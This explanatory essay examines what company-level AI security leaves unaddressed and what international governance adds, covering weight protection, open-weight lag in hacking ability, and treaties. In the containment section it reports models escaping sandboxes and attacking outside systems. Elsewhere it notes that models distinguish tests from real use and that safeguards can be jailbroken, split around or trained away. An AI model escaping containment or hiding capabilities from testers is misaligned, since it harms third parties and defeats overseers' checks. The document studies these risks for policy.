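# International Governance of AI and Other Cognitive Technologies: What System Security Leaves Open

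## What system security protects and what international governance adds

International governance of AI and other cognitive technologies consists of the rules, institutions and shared practices that states, and companies in different countries, use to constrain or coordinate what they do with those technologies. System-level security is narrower, covering the measures that a developer or operator applies to its own system, such as protecting its files, screening its users, blocking harmful requests and monitoring use. Strong company security and international agreements can each exist without the other, so anyone who designs or judges an international arrangement needs to know what companies' own measures already achieve.

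### Basic terms

Cognitive technologies perform, read or alter mental work. Most today are AI systems, which take on what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls cognitive tasks: processing information, solving problems, making decisions and thinking creatively. The rest are neurotechnologies, which are devices and methods that record, interpret or change activity in the nervous system. One example is an implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor by intending to move it.

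Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Because these models change over time, a rule for "frontier AI" needs a date or a measurable test. A model is the trained program, while a system is the model plus the software around it, such as a chat window and content filters. Some safeguards are in the model and others are only in the surrounding software, so someone who copies the model can run it without the latter.

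A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model. A thief who takes the weights avoids the cost of training, which is far higher than the cost of running the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated running cost of under half a cent for about 750 words of text.

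An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Other models fall between fully private and open. A company may offer a model only through its own app, let programmers send requests to it, or let customers adjust it on the company's servers. "Open source" is a stricter label that usually also requires releasing the training code and data, and most publicly released models do not meet it.

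Compute is the computing capacity used to train or run AI, supplied mainly by specialised chips in data centres. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations in its training run. A common rule of thumb is that this total is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of data would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, so 10,000 of them would finish this run in about 17 days. Stocks of chips are usually compared in "H100-equivalents". A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies, so a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would not cover this model.

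Compute attracts regulators because it is physical. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that outsiders can detect large clusters, sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, chips can be counted, and a few firms dominate key steps of chip production. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these properties to the same degree. They are easy to copy, which helps diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to others through release, theft, copying or independent work.

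### The layers of system-level security

The outermost layer keeps outsiders, and most insiders, away from the weights. The developer and any cloud company that hosts the model install it. RAND's study supplies the usual terms for describing how strong this protection is. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and scored how feasible each was for five classes of attacker. It then assigned protective measures to five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop.

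| Level | Attackers a system at this level can likely stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights kept on servers only; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights; an insider-threat programme; two independent security layers |
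| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; eight independent layers |

The definitions of the security levels are less certain at the higher levels. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed in principle about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and two years later it remains a design goal. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* as a preliminary draft, meant to give laboratories the option of reaching that level by 2028 or 2029.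 They plan for an attacker comparable to a thousand specialists working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, and they leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

Companies have mostly aimed lower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had at the time. The policy's security standard for more dangerous models covered threats from criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against theft by state-level adversaries. Bengio and colleagues note that other developers have made no public security commitment.

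Even perfect protection of a model's weights doesn't stop a competitor from training its own model, nor does it protect the techniques used to build the original. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that some of the techniques behind a strong model can be conveyed in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen. A firewall therefore can't stop a departing engineer from taking them along.

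Next, the company that sells access can screen users. It may check identities, refuse certain countries or reserve a sensitive capability for approved customers. The framework of Naver, a South Korean developer, allows it to limit a risky system to authorised users. Screening keeps out known bad customers, but it works less well against people who use other people's accounts, and it doesn't affect a rival's customers. Paying customers can also gain something lasting through distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a stronger model's outputs without access to its weights. US agencies allege that six China-based firms did this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

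Developers also train the model itself to refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and training shifts it towards the answers they prefer. In adversarial training, developers write attacks that trick the model into a harmful answer and then train it to handle them. These methods stop most plain requests for help with a crime, but a determined user can still get around them. Bengio and colleagues cite one public exercise that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Anyone who holds the weights can also undo the refusals with a modest amount of further training. Removing dangerous material from the training data is harder to undo. Bengio and colleagues report that it can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some useful knowledge.

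Filters are separate software that the operator runs to check each request before the model sees it and each answer before the user does. They catch much of what refusal training misses but require extra computation. A user can still get around them by splitting a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. A filter also covers only one supplier's service. In July 2026, a security team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, asked proprietary models for help investigating a break-in. The models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the team used a Chinese model instead, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. Attackers can switch suppliers just as easily as these defenders did.

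Monitoring means that the company keeps logs, looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations over time, and closes accounts. The company may also read the model's written reasoning for signs of deception, though this is unreliable. Monitoring lets the company correct its mistakes after release more directly than any other layer does. But it works only while the model runs on the company's own machines. If somebody runs a copy elsewhere, the company can't log how it is used or cut off the user's access.

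Containment, the last layer, applies mainly before release. Testers place the model in a sandbox, an isolated software environment that should prevent it from affecting anything outside. They often switch off the other safeguards to see what the model can do, so safety then depends heavily on the isolation. The Hugging Face break-in began in such a test. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills without the usual guardrails when they escaped onto the internet and attacked the other firm's systems. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, report that Anthropic's models also escaped internal testing. A sandbox can protect outsiders very well, but they have no say in how well a laboratory builds it, and it does not contain models being tested at other laboratories.

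### Why the unit of protection matters

All six layers protect a single system, and each applies only to the operator who chose it. RAND states that its measures are for AI organisations to apply to themselves, and that securing particular copies has no value once a model is public. A government may worry about harm from a different operator, a company in another state, or a released copy with no central operator.

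Suppose a careful developer has a model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in the software that runs power grids. It applies every layer well, and the chance of serious misuse through its system is 1% a year. Then three others acquire the same capability. One trains its own model in another country and screens customers loosely, one distils the original and adds few filters, and one publishes its weights. Their yearly chances of serious misuse are 5%, 5% and 20%. If the four risks are independent, the chance of at least one serious misuse in a year is 1 − (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.80), or about 28.5%. If the careful developer halves its risk, the total falls to about 28.2%.

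The figures are invented, and others would give a different total. If all four had been as careful as the first developer and nobody had published weights, the total would have been about 4%. In the example, system security works wherever an operator applies it, but the total depends on how many operators hold the capability and how careful the least careful of them are, neither of which the first developer controls.

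Domestic law can require safeguards across a whole jurisdiction. The EU's AI Act, South Korea's framework act on AI and California's SB 53 all impose duties on developers, so an operator no longer chooses every safeguard for itself. International governance can commit several states to require similar safeguards, withhold chips from some buyers, refrain from certain projects, or warn one another. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) describes the management of AI risk as a collective action problem: each company pays for its own precautions while much of the benefit goes to others, so companies will tend to take too few unless governments set minimum standards together. How large the remaining risk is, and whether an agreement would reduce it, are separate questions.

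### Forms of international governance

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It binds each state that has consented to it, usually by ratification, and generally does not bind others. In most cases it applies to companies only through the domestic law that a member state passes to carry it out. Whether a text is a treaty depends on whether the parties intended to create legal obligations, not on its title. Governments have called binding agreements conventions, protocols and even memoranda.

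A political declaration records what governments believe or intend but creates no legal obligations. The best-known example for AI is the Bletchley Declaration, which followed the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. A government that ignores a declaration may damage its reputation, but it breaks no law. Governments can, however, agree on declarations quickly and without a vote in parliament.

Technical standards specify how to do or measure something, such as how to test a model for a dangerous capability or store an encryption key. They are voluntary until a statute, licence or contract requires them. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI works in a similar way. It is guidance, but it helps companies meet binding duties under the AI Act. A standard can therefore matter more than its legal status suggests, and the technical committee that writes it may end up deciding what a vague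 legal duty means.

An export control is a domestic law with effects abroad. A government forbids its firms to sell certain goods, such as advanced chips, to certain buyers without a licence. The law binds the exporters but places no obligation on the buyers' country, which has not agreed to it, though it may affect that country more than most treaties would. The head of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reportedly told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get 16,000. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* cites this remark as evidence that the American controls work.

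A club of states admits members on conditions and gives them something that outsiders lack, such as access to chips or shared test results. Its legal force depends on whether it rests on a treaty or, like the G7, on political understandings, which let a member leave without breaching a legal obligation. In a bilateral channel, two governments agree on who will contact whom, and about what. Most channels carry no duty beyond the promise to talk, although two states can write a binding duty to notify into an agreement.

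An agreement's legal force often differs from its practical effect. A state may cheat on a treaty that nobody can check, and may keep to a non-binding declaration for years because doing so suits it. Assessing any proposal therefore means asking whether it is binding, on whom, and who would notice a breach.

### The order of decisions

A sensible designer starts with the risks that remain when operators secure their systems properly, and chooses an instrument fairly late. An agreement that only repeats good security practice adds little. Existing arrangements may already address some of the remaining risks, and checking what they require can make a new negotiation unnecessary. The risks still unaddressed help show what to restrict, which might be chips, large training runs, particular capabilities, the release of weights or certain uses.

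That choice constrains nearly every later one. An institution that counts chips needs different members and staff from one that judges dangerous capabilities. Verification, meaning compliance checks that the other parties can trust, is far easier for a building full of hardware than for an idea in a researcher's head. The quality of those checks then determines how tempted parties will be to break the agreement. If one party could make a breakout, a secret advance in breach of agreed limits, the others will want to know their response window, which is how long they have to respond before they lose their position. The benefits of membership and the rules for leaving must account for that window.

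Even states that trust each other must also decide how to handle chips and models that spread to parties outside the agreement, and accidents that cross borders before anyone has worked out whose system caused them. Neurotechnology raises the same decisions in the same order, but the answers differ because what needs protecting may be a recording of someone's brain activity.

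## Identifying the risks that remain when a system is secure

To find out what an agreement would have to deal with, a designer can take one dangerous capability, assume that the first developer to have it protects its own system perfectly, and ask how the capability could still hurt someone. In reality safeguards fail, sometimes badly. The assumption is only a way to identify the risks that more security at that developer won't remove.

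The designer works through one capability at a time because a measure that delays one danger may do nothing about another. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate pathways in the same way, though they study far more extreme outcomes. They point out that blocking a necessary step lowers the risk from one pathway, but that we can't draw conclusions about the total risk without examining the others. They also want separate evidence for each step, which helps guard against assuming that a model that can hack will bring down a country.

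Choosing the capability takes some guesswork, because a designer often won't know for certain whether a model has it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

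Hacking makes a good test case, since government institutes have measured it in both closed and open-weight models. Take again the careful developer with the grid-hacking model, and suppose that nobody steals the model or gets past its safeguards. Harm can still come by five routes:

- another developer publishes the weights of a comparable model;
- a rival builds the capability independently and guards it less well;
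- a state or company uses the capability with full permission;
- harm crosses a border before the affected state knows about it;
- racing between developers, or the concentration of power in a few of them, causes harm that no single developer can prevent.

For each route the designer needs to know who would have to behave differently, and whose law reaches them.

### Open release by another developer

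The first developer's security does not stop a second developer from publishing its own model's weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards on existing copies or withdraw the model.

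Some protections survive the publication of a model's weights, and among these, filtered training data is harder to undo than refusal training. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, says it removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish by November 2026. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports the company's own results on a hacking test, in which the filtered model scored 81.0% and a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. The filtered model still beat its predecessor. These results suggest that filtering slows the spread of a capability but does not stop it.

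Open release also has benefits. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to special tasks, and safety research that requires access to the weights, including some of AISI's own. Defenders can also use open models, as Hugging Face did with the open-weight GLM-5.2 during the July 2026 break-in. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026) replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both may be right, since a security team can act on what a model finds much faster than a hospital can. The balance of benefits and risks therefore depends on how long defenders have before the weights are released.

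### How many months one developer's safeguards buy

Two organisations have measured how long open models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models only on hacking. It gave them 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technical non-expert could do to ones that call for a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about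 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Overall, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

Suppose the careful developer releases its grid-hacking model on 1 January, with safeguards that stop every misuse. Comparable open weights would appear around 1 May if the overall average applies, or between 1 May and 1 August if the range for hacking applies. An attacker could then use the open model instead, probably for less money. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

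Over two years, then, perfect safeguards at one developer keep the capability out of attackers' hands for four to seven months, or 17% to 29% of the time. The delay exists because catching up is difficult, and the safeguards keep attackers away from the original system in the meantime.

How much the lag helps depends on what defenders do in that time. If grid operators get access to the model on 1 January and need nine months to find and repair the flaws in their systems, a four-month lag leaves them exposed for five months and a seven-month lag for two months. With a ten-month lag, the top of AISI's range for 2025, they would finish in time.

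### Why an average lag can mislead

The lag varies by test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a general lag of about three months in October 2025 and one of about seven months on a 2026 test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. AISI's results suggest that the gap in hacking is closing, but Barry's do not continue that trend. Neither result is conclusive because the two used different tests.

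Comparing a pair of models also doesn't give a precise lag. In Epoch AI's table, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after Kimi. Some of the error probably affects all models alike, so the ranking is more reliable than the ranges suggest. Points also don't convert to months at a fixed rate. Epoch AI put the average gap at eight points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took more than eight months to make that improvement.

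For a dangerous capability, a sudden jump matters more than the average rate of progress. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in two closed models of April 2026, and warned that the lag it measured between closed and open models does not predict whether open models will repeat them. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a later AISI test, two newer OpenAI models took control of a hardened simulated company network in every run they completed, while an older one failed every time. A capability can therefore go from absent to reliable within a few model releases, a change that would barely show up in an average over many tests. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and the network had no human defenders, so the result doesn't show that the models could beat a well-run company.

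After such a jump, rivals may need much longer than four months. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release, but rated it significantly below the best closed American models. The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. One test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measured whether a model could turn a known flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, against an average of 76.2% for top American models.

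The gap is small on other tasks. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, a Russian-language news item, reports two tests by the company Vals in which an open DeepSeek model averaged 73% and OpenAI's restricted hacking model averaged 81%. The models followed multi-step instructions in these tests, which may be easier than planning an attack, and a news item is weak evidence for the figures.

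An open model can also do damage without matching the frontier. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which Barry placed six to seven months behind, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A designer should therefore ask when open models will be capable enough to cause the harm in question, which may be well before they equal the best closed model.

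### Rivals and authorised users

A rival that develops the capability and keeps its weights private poses a smaller problem than one that publishes them, because it can still monitor its customers and withdraw the model. The risk depends on how careful the rival is, and several such rivals may appear within weeks. In Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.3, both released on 5 February 2026. Google followed two weeks later with 156.6, and Meta in April with 155.1. Alibaba's best model that April scored 150.2, about level with GPT-5 from the previous August. More developers will be able to build the capability as training requirements fall.

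Companies vary a good deal in how much care they take. Boulanin and colleagues, who consulted more than 200 experts from industry, universities and governments, found the major companies inconsistent in their efforts and uneven in what they disclosed. Small and medium-sized firms commonly told them that addressing dangerous uses of their products was rarely a top priority. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing severe risks, but Bengio and colleagues note that most such measures remain voluntary.

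Authorised use poses a different problem, because it can cause harm even when the safeguards work. As Sienicki and Sienicki put it, human misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended. Boulanin and colleagues define misuse as deliberate use that a technology's creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. Suppose the careful developer sells its grid-hacking model to its own government, whose cyber command then uses it against a foreign power network. The developer intended the sale, the customer passed every check, and the filters let approved requests through. The attack cuts off a foreign city's electricity, but it is not misuse under Boulanin and colleagues' definition.

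Companies can be authorised users too. A developer always has access to its own model, often before anyone else, and can use it to gain an advantage over competitors or customers. Its security team has no reason to object, since the team's job is to keep outsiders out.

### Harm that crosses a border first

A secure system can also cause damage abroad by accident. Suppose an electricity company asks the model to find and repair flaws in its network, and the repair disables a controller that a neighbouring country's grid depends on. The company's records show that the job succeeded, while the neighbour sees an unexplained blackout. Each has only part of the evidence, and unless some rule requires them to share it, they may take days to find the cause.

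A state may notice harm at once and still not know where it came from. Boulanin and colleagues describe an audio clip, made with AI, that appeared during the legally required quiet period before Slovakia's 2023 election. In it, the pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud. He denied that the clip was genuine, and he lost. Observers still disagree about whether it changed the result, and nobody has firmly established that Russia was involved.

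Some states also know less than others about what is coming. Only defenders who can use the most capable closed systems get the months of preparation that AISI describes. A country whose companies and institutes lack this access may first learn that a capability exists when someone uses it against that country. Better security at the developer could make this worse if it means fewer outsiders see the model early.

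### Racing and concentrated power

Competition puts pressure on every developer at once. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and if it refuses a military contract, another company may accept it. Power can also concentrate even when every system is safe, because the firms that own the most capable models are best placed to profit from them and to build the next ones. Strong security doesn't reduce this advantage and may protect it.

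In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent survey on these questions. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

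The researchers found participants through their own database of specialists, nominations by colleagues, professional networks and a public form for volunteers. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive research contributions. Of the 826 people invited from the database or on a colleague's nomination, 163 took part. Participants rated only the risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

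For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this for a business-as-usual scenario, in which organisations and governments add no new AI-specific measures, and for a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk and who was most responsible for dealing with it.

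| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues give a range of 14% to 17% across competitive dynamics and governance failure, which puts governance failure near 14%. The 95% interval for competitive dynamics runs from 12.0% to 21.6%. The experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and they saw users and the public as the most vulnerable.

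These percentages are averages of what people believe, and nobody can check them against a record of past AI catastrophes. The sample probably includes too many worried people, since some participants volunteered and all of them rated risks in their own speciality. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates for AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, but those tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths. The Delphi study set a much lower threshold, which a single very destructive hurricane could meet by causing more than $100 billion in losses. The rows of the table also can't be added together, because one disaster could count under several risks.

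Such a survey can show what specialists worry about most and whether they still do after reading one another's reasons. It gives a designer grounds for taking racing and concentrated power seriously alongside hacking and weapons, but not for relying on 16.6% rather than 8% or 25%.

Saeri and colleagues argue from the experts' written comments that safeguards on a model cannot resolve structural dynamics, namely economies of scale in compute, advantages that reinforce themselves, and the way commercial and political power strengthen each other. This is the researchers' interpretation, since the survey had no question about which measures would work. For the concentration of power, the argument is convincing on its own, because a filter that blocks harmful requests does not change who owns the model. Racing looks easier to address, since the experts thought that pragmatic measures would cut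 its chance of catastrophe by more than half, the largest proportional fall in the table. But those measures could include government action as well as company safeguards, and each expert may have imagined a different set.

### Whether governance matters more than security

The five routes are not proof that governance is now a larger concern than security, a claim sometimes made by people who favour international agreements. The routes were identified by assuming that security has succeeded, so only problems of other kinds could be found. A fair comparison must also include the possibility that security fails.

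Suppose comparable open weights would normally appear after four months, and an agreement would delay them by another twelve. Suppose also that each month there is a fixed chance, p, that someone steals the first developer's weights and publishes them, which ends the protection immediately. The expected number of protected months is the sum of (1 − p)ᵏ for k from 1 to N, where N is 4 without the agreement and 16 with it.

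| Monthly chance of theft | Protected months without the agreement | Protected months with it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 5% | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| 1% | 3.9 | 14.7 |

When theft is very likely, improving security from the top row to the bottom adds about a month and a half, and so does the agreement. When the monthly chance of theft is 5%, better security adds less than half a month and the agreement adds seven months. These figures are invented and make the large assumption that the agreement works, but they show how the benefits of security and an agreement depend on each other. An agreement helps little if a thief can soon publish the model anyway. Even excellent security has little benefit once somebody else publishes a similar model. Governance is therefore the larger concern only where security is already fairly good.

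There is also a serious case that better security, domestic law and liability (a duty to pay for the harm one causes) would remove most of the risk, so the world could do without most international governance. Boulanin and colleagues themselves think that consistent use of responsible practices could prevent or reduce most of the dangers that civilian AI poses to peace, although they doubt that companies will manage it without governments. Saeri and colleagues add that measures at the developer level can reduce many risks at once, because the same model may help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons. Few companies can build frontier models, and they work in even fewer countries, so a handful of national laws could cover them all. States can pass those laws without waiting for one another.

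Legislation and liability work best when the rivals are in the same country. A single American statute could bind all four of the companies that came within two points of one another in early 2026, but it would not bind Alibaba, which is Chinese. Liability would give each of the four a reason to be careful even where the statute was vague.

The case is weaker for open release, but it still has some force. The leading open models in these hacking tests came from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, all in China, where Chinese law can stop them from publishing but American law can't. Beijing has its own reasons to use that power. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, citing the danger to critical infrastructure. The two governments, acting separately, might therefore achieve much of what a treaty would. They have not done so yet, and The Next Web reported in August that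 the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk did not cover open models.

Domestic law can also restrict what companies do with their own models. It does little about a government's authorised use abroad, since the government that would enforce the law is the one ordering the use. Domestic law only partly addresses harm across borders. It can require a developer to report an accident to its own regulator, and a court may later award damages to foreign victims, but neither warns a neighbouring country while a blackout is spreading.

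Racing is also easier to limit within a country than between countries. National rules can hold domestic competitors to one standard, and competition law can deal with a company that grows too powerful at home. Internationally, governments face the same temptation that companies face without shared rules. If a government tightens its rules alone, it bears the burden and a foreign rival may take the lead. The case for relying on national measures is therefore strongest when only one or two countries have developers that can reach the capability in question, and it weakens as more countries join them.

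## Checking what existing international arrangements require

Governments have already signed, endorsed or announced a good many arrangements on AI. One of them may already deal with a route to harm that a designer is worried about, so it is worth reading what they require before proposing another. Announcements usually lead with the number of countries involved, which is a poor guide. Five questions work better:

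1. Who belongs?
2. What must members do?
3. Is it binding?
4. Who checks?
5. What follows a breach?

How many countries join an agreement matters less than whether the members include those that can build the capability. The developers closest to the frontier in early 2026 were American or Chinese. An agreement among a hundred other countries would not bind these developers at home, though it might affect what they can sell abroad.

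A duty has to be specific enough that others can tell when a state has broken it. A state that has promised to "cooperate on safety" can hold one meeting a year and claim to have complied. But if it has promised to report serious incidents within 15 days, anyone who learns of one it didn't report in time can show that it broke its promise.

The answer to the third question should include a date as well as a yes or no, because a signed treaty may not be in force. Even a treaty in force may exempt the activity in question. To show that it complies, a state may report on itself, let other members review it, or admit independent inspectors. Its rivals have more reason to believe the inspectors. The response to a breach also has to come in time. A fine imposed two years after a model's weights are released does little to contain the model, because anyone could download them on the first day.

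An arrangement can still work even if its answer to one question is poor. For example, an emergency phone line between two capitals doesn't need penalties because both sides want it to work, whereas a limit on development does because a party that cheats may gain a great deal.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind, and counted 21 signatories after Albania signed on 15 June 2026. The United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU have signed, but China has not.

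The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article in Portfolio that draws on an analysis by the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, reports that in September only the EU had ratified. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, the treaty still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them by member states.

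Once three months have passed since the fifth ratification, the convention enters into force on the first day of the next month. If the fifth ratification came on 10 January 2027, the three months would end on 10 April and the convention would take effect on 1 May.

Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of a binding treaty but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments that sign can say they support human rights in AI without having to change their laws yet. Portfolio adds that signing also creates a legal duty under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which says that a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify. The duty is weak, because it would be hard to prove that any single AI project defeats the purpose of so broad a text, and a state can end the duty by announcing that it won't ratify.

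Even if it were in force, the convention would leave out much of what worries people about frontier AI. It applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. Each party can choose whether to apply the treaty's obligations to other companies or take other measures towards the same ends. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence and most research on unreleased systems. In the example of the developer that sells a grid-hacking model to its government's cyber command, the cyber command could rely on the national security or national defence exemption.

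Parties will report on their own progress to a Conference of the Parties, which can't start work until the convention is in force. The Conference could interpret the text, follow how members apply it and gradually settle what they expect of one another, though it is not a court and cannot impose sanctions. Portfolio suggests that this influence is one reason governments hesitate to ratify, along with the ordinary slowness of parliaments and ministries. If that is right, states take the convention more seriously than its lack of penalties would imply.

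### The EU AI Act's reach over foreign developers

The AI Act is EU law rather than an international agreement, but it has effects abroad that most international texts lack. It applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most foreign providers must also appoint a representative in the EU whom the regulator can contact.

Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* lists the Act's basic duties for developers. They must document their models for regulators, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such risk. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. Some of these duties make system-level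 security a legal requirement.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, checks compliance for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market.

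A large American company with European customers has good reason to comply. The threat of penalties is weaker for a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe. The Act covers free models too, and its open-source exemption does not lift the duties that come with systemic risk. But a fine is hard to collect from a company with no European assets, and an order to withdraw a model does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe, which denies Europeans access to it but does not reduce the risk to the rest of the world.

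The Act doesn't govern systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It is strongest in commercial supply, where it names who checks compliance and sets a penalty large enough to concern a board of directors. It is the only arrangement discussed here that does both.

### The United Nations and the Delhi Declaration

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025, both limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarize the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts each year. The Assembly asked for reports that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies and other groups, and the Assembly scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

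Every UN member can take part in the Dialogue, including states that have no AI industry and would otherwise hear about a dangerous capability late, but it doesn't require any of them to act afterwards. A yearly report is also slow, given that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months. A capability could appear in a closed model after one report and in an open model before the next.

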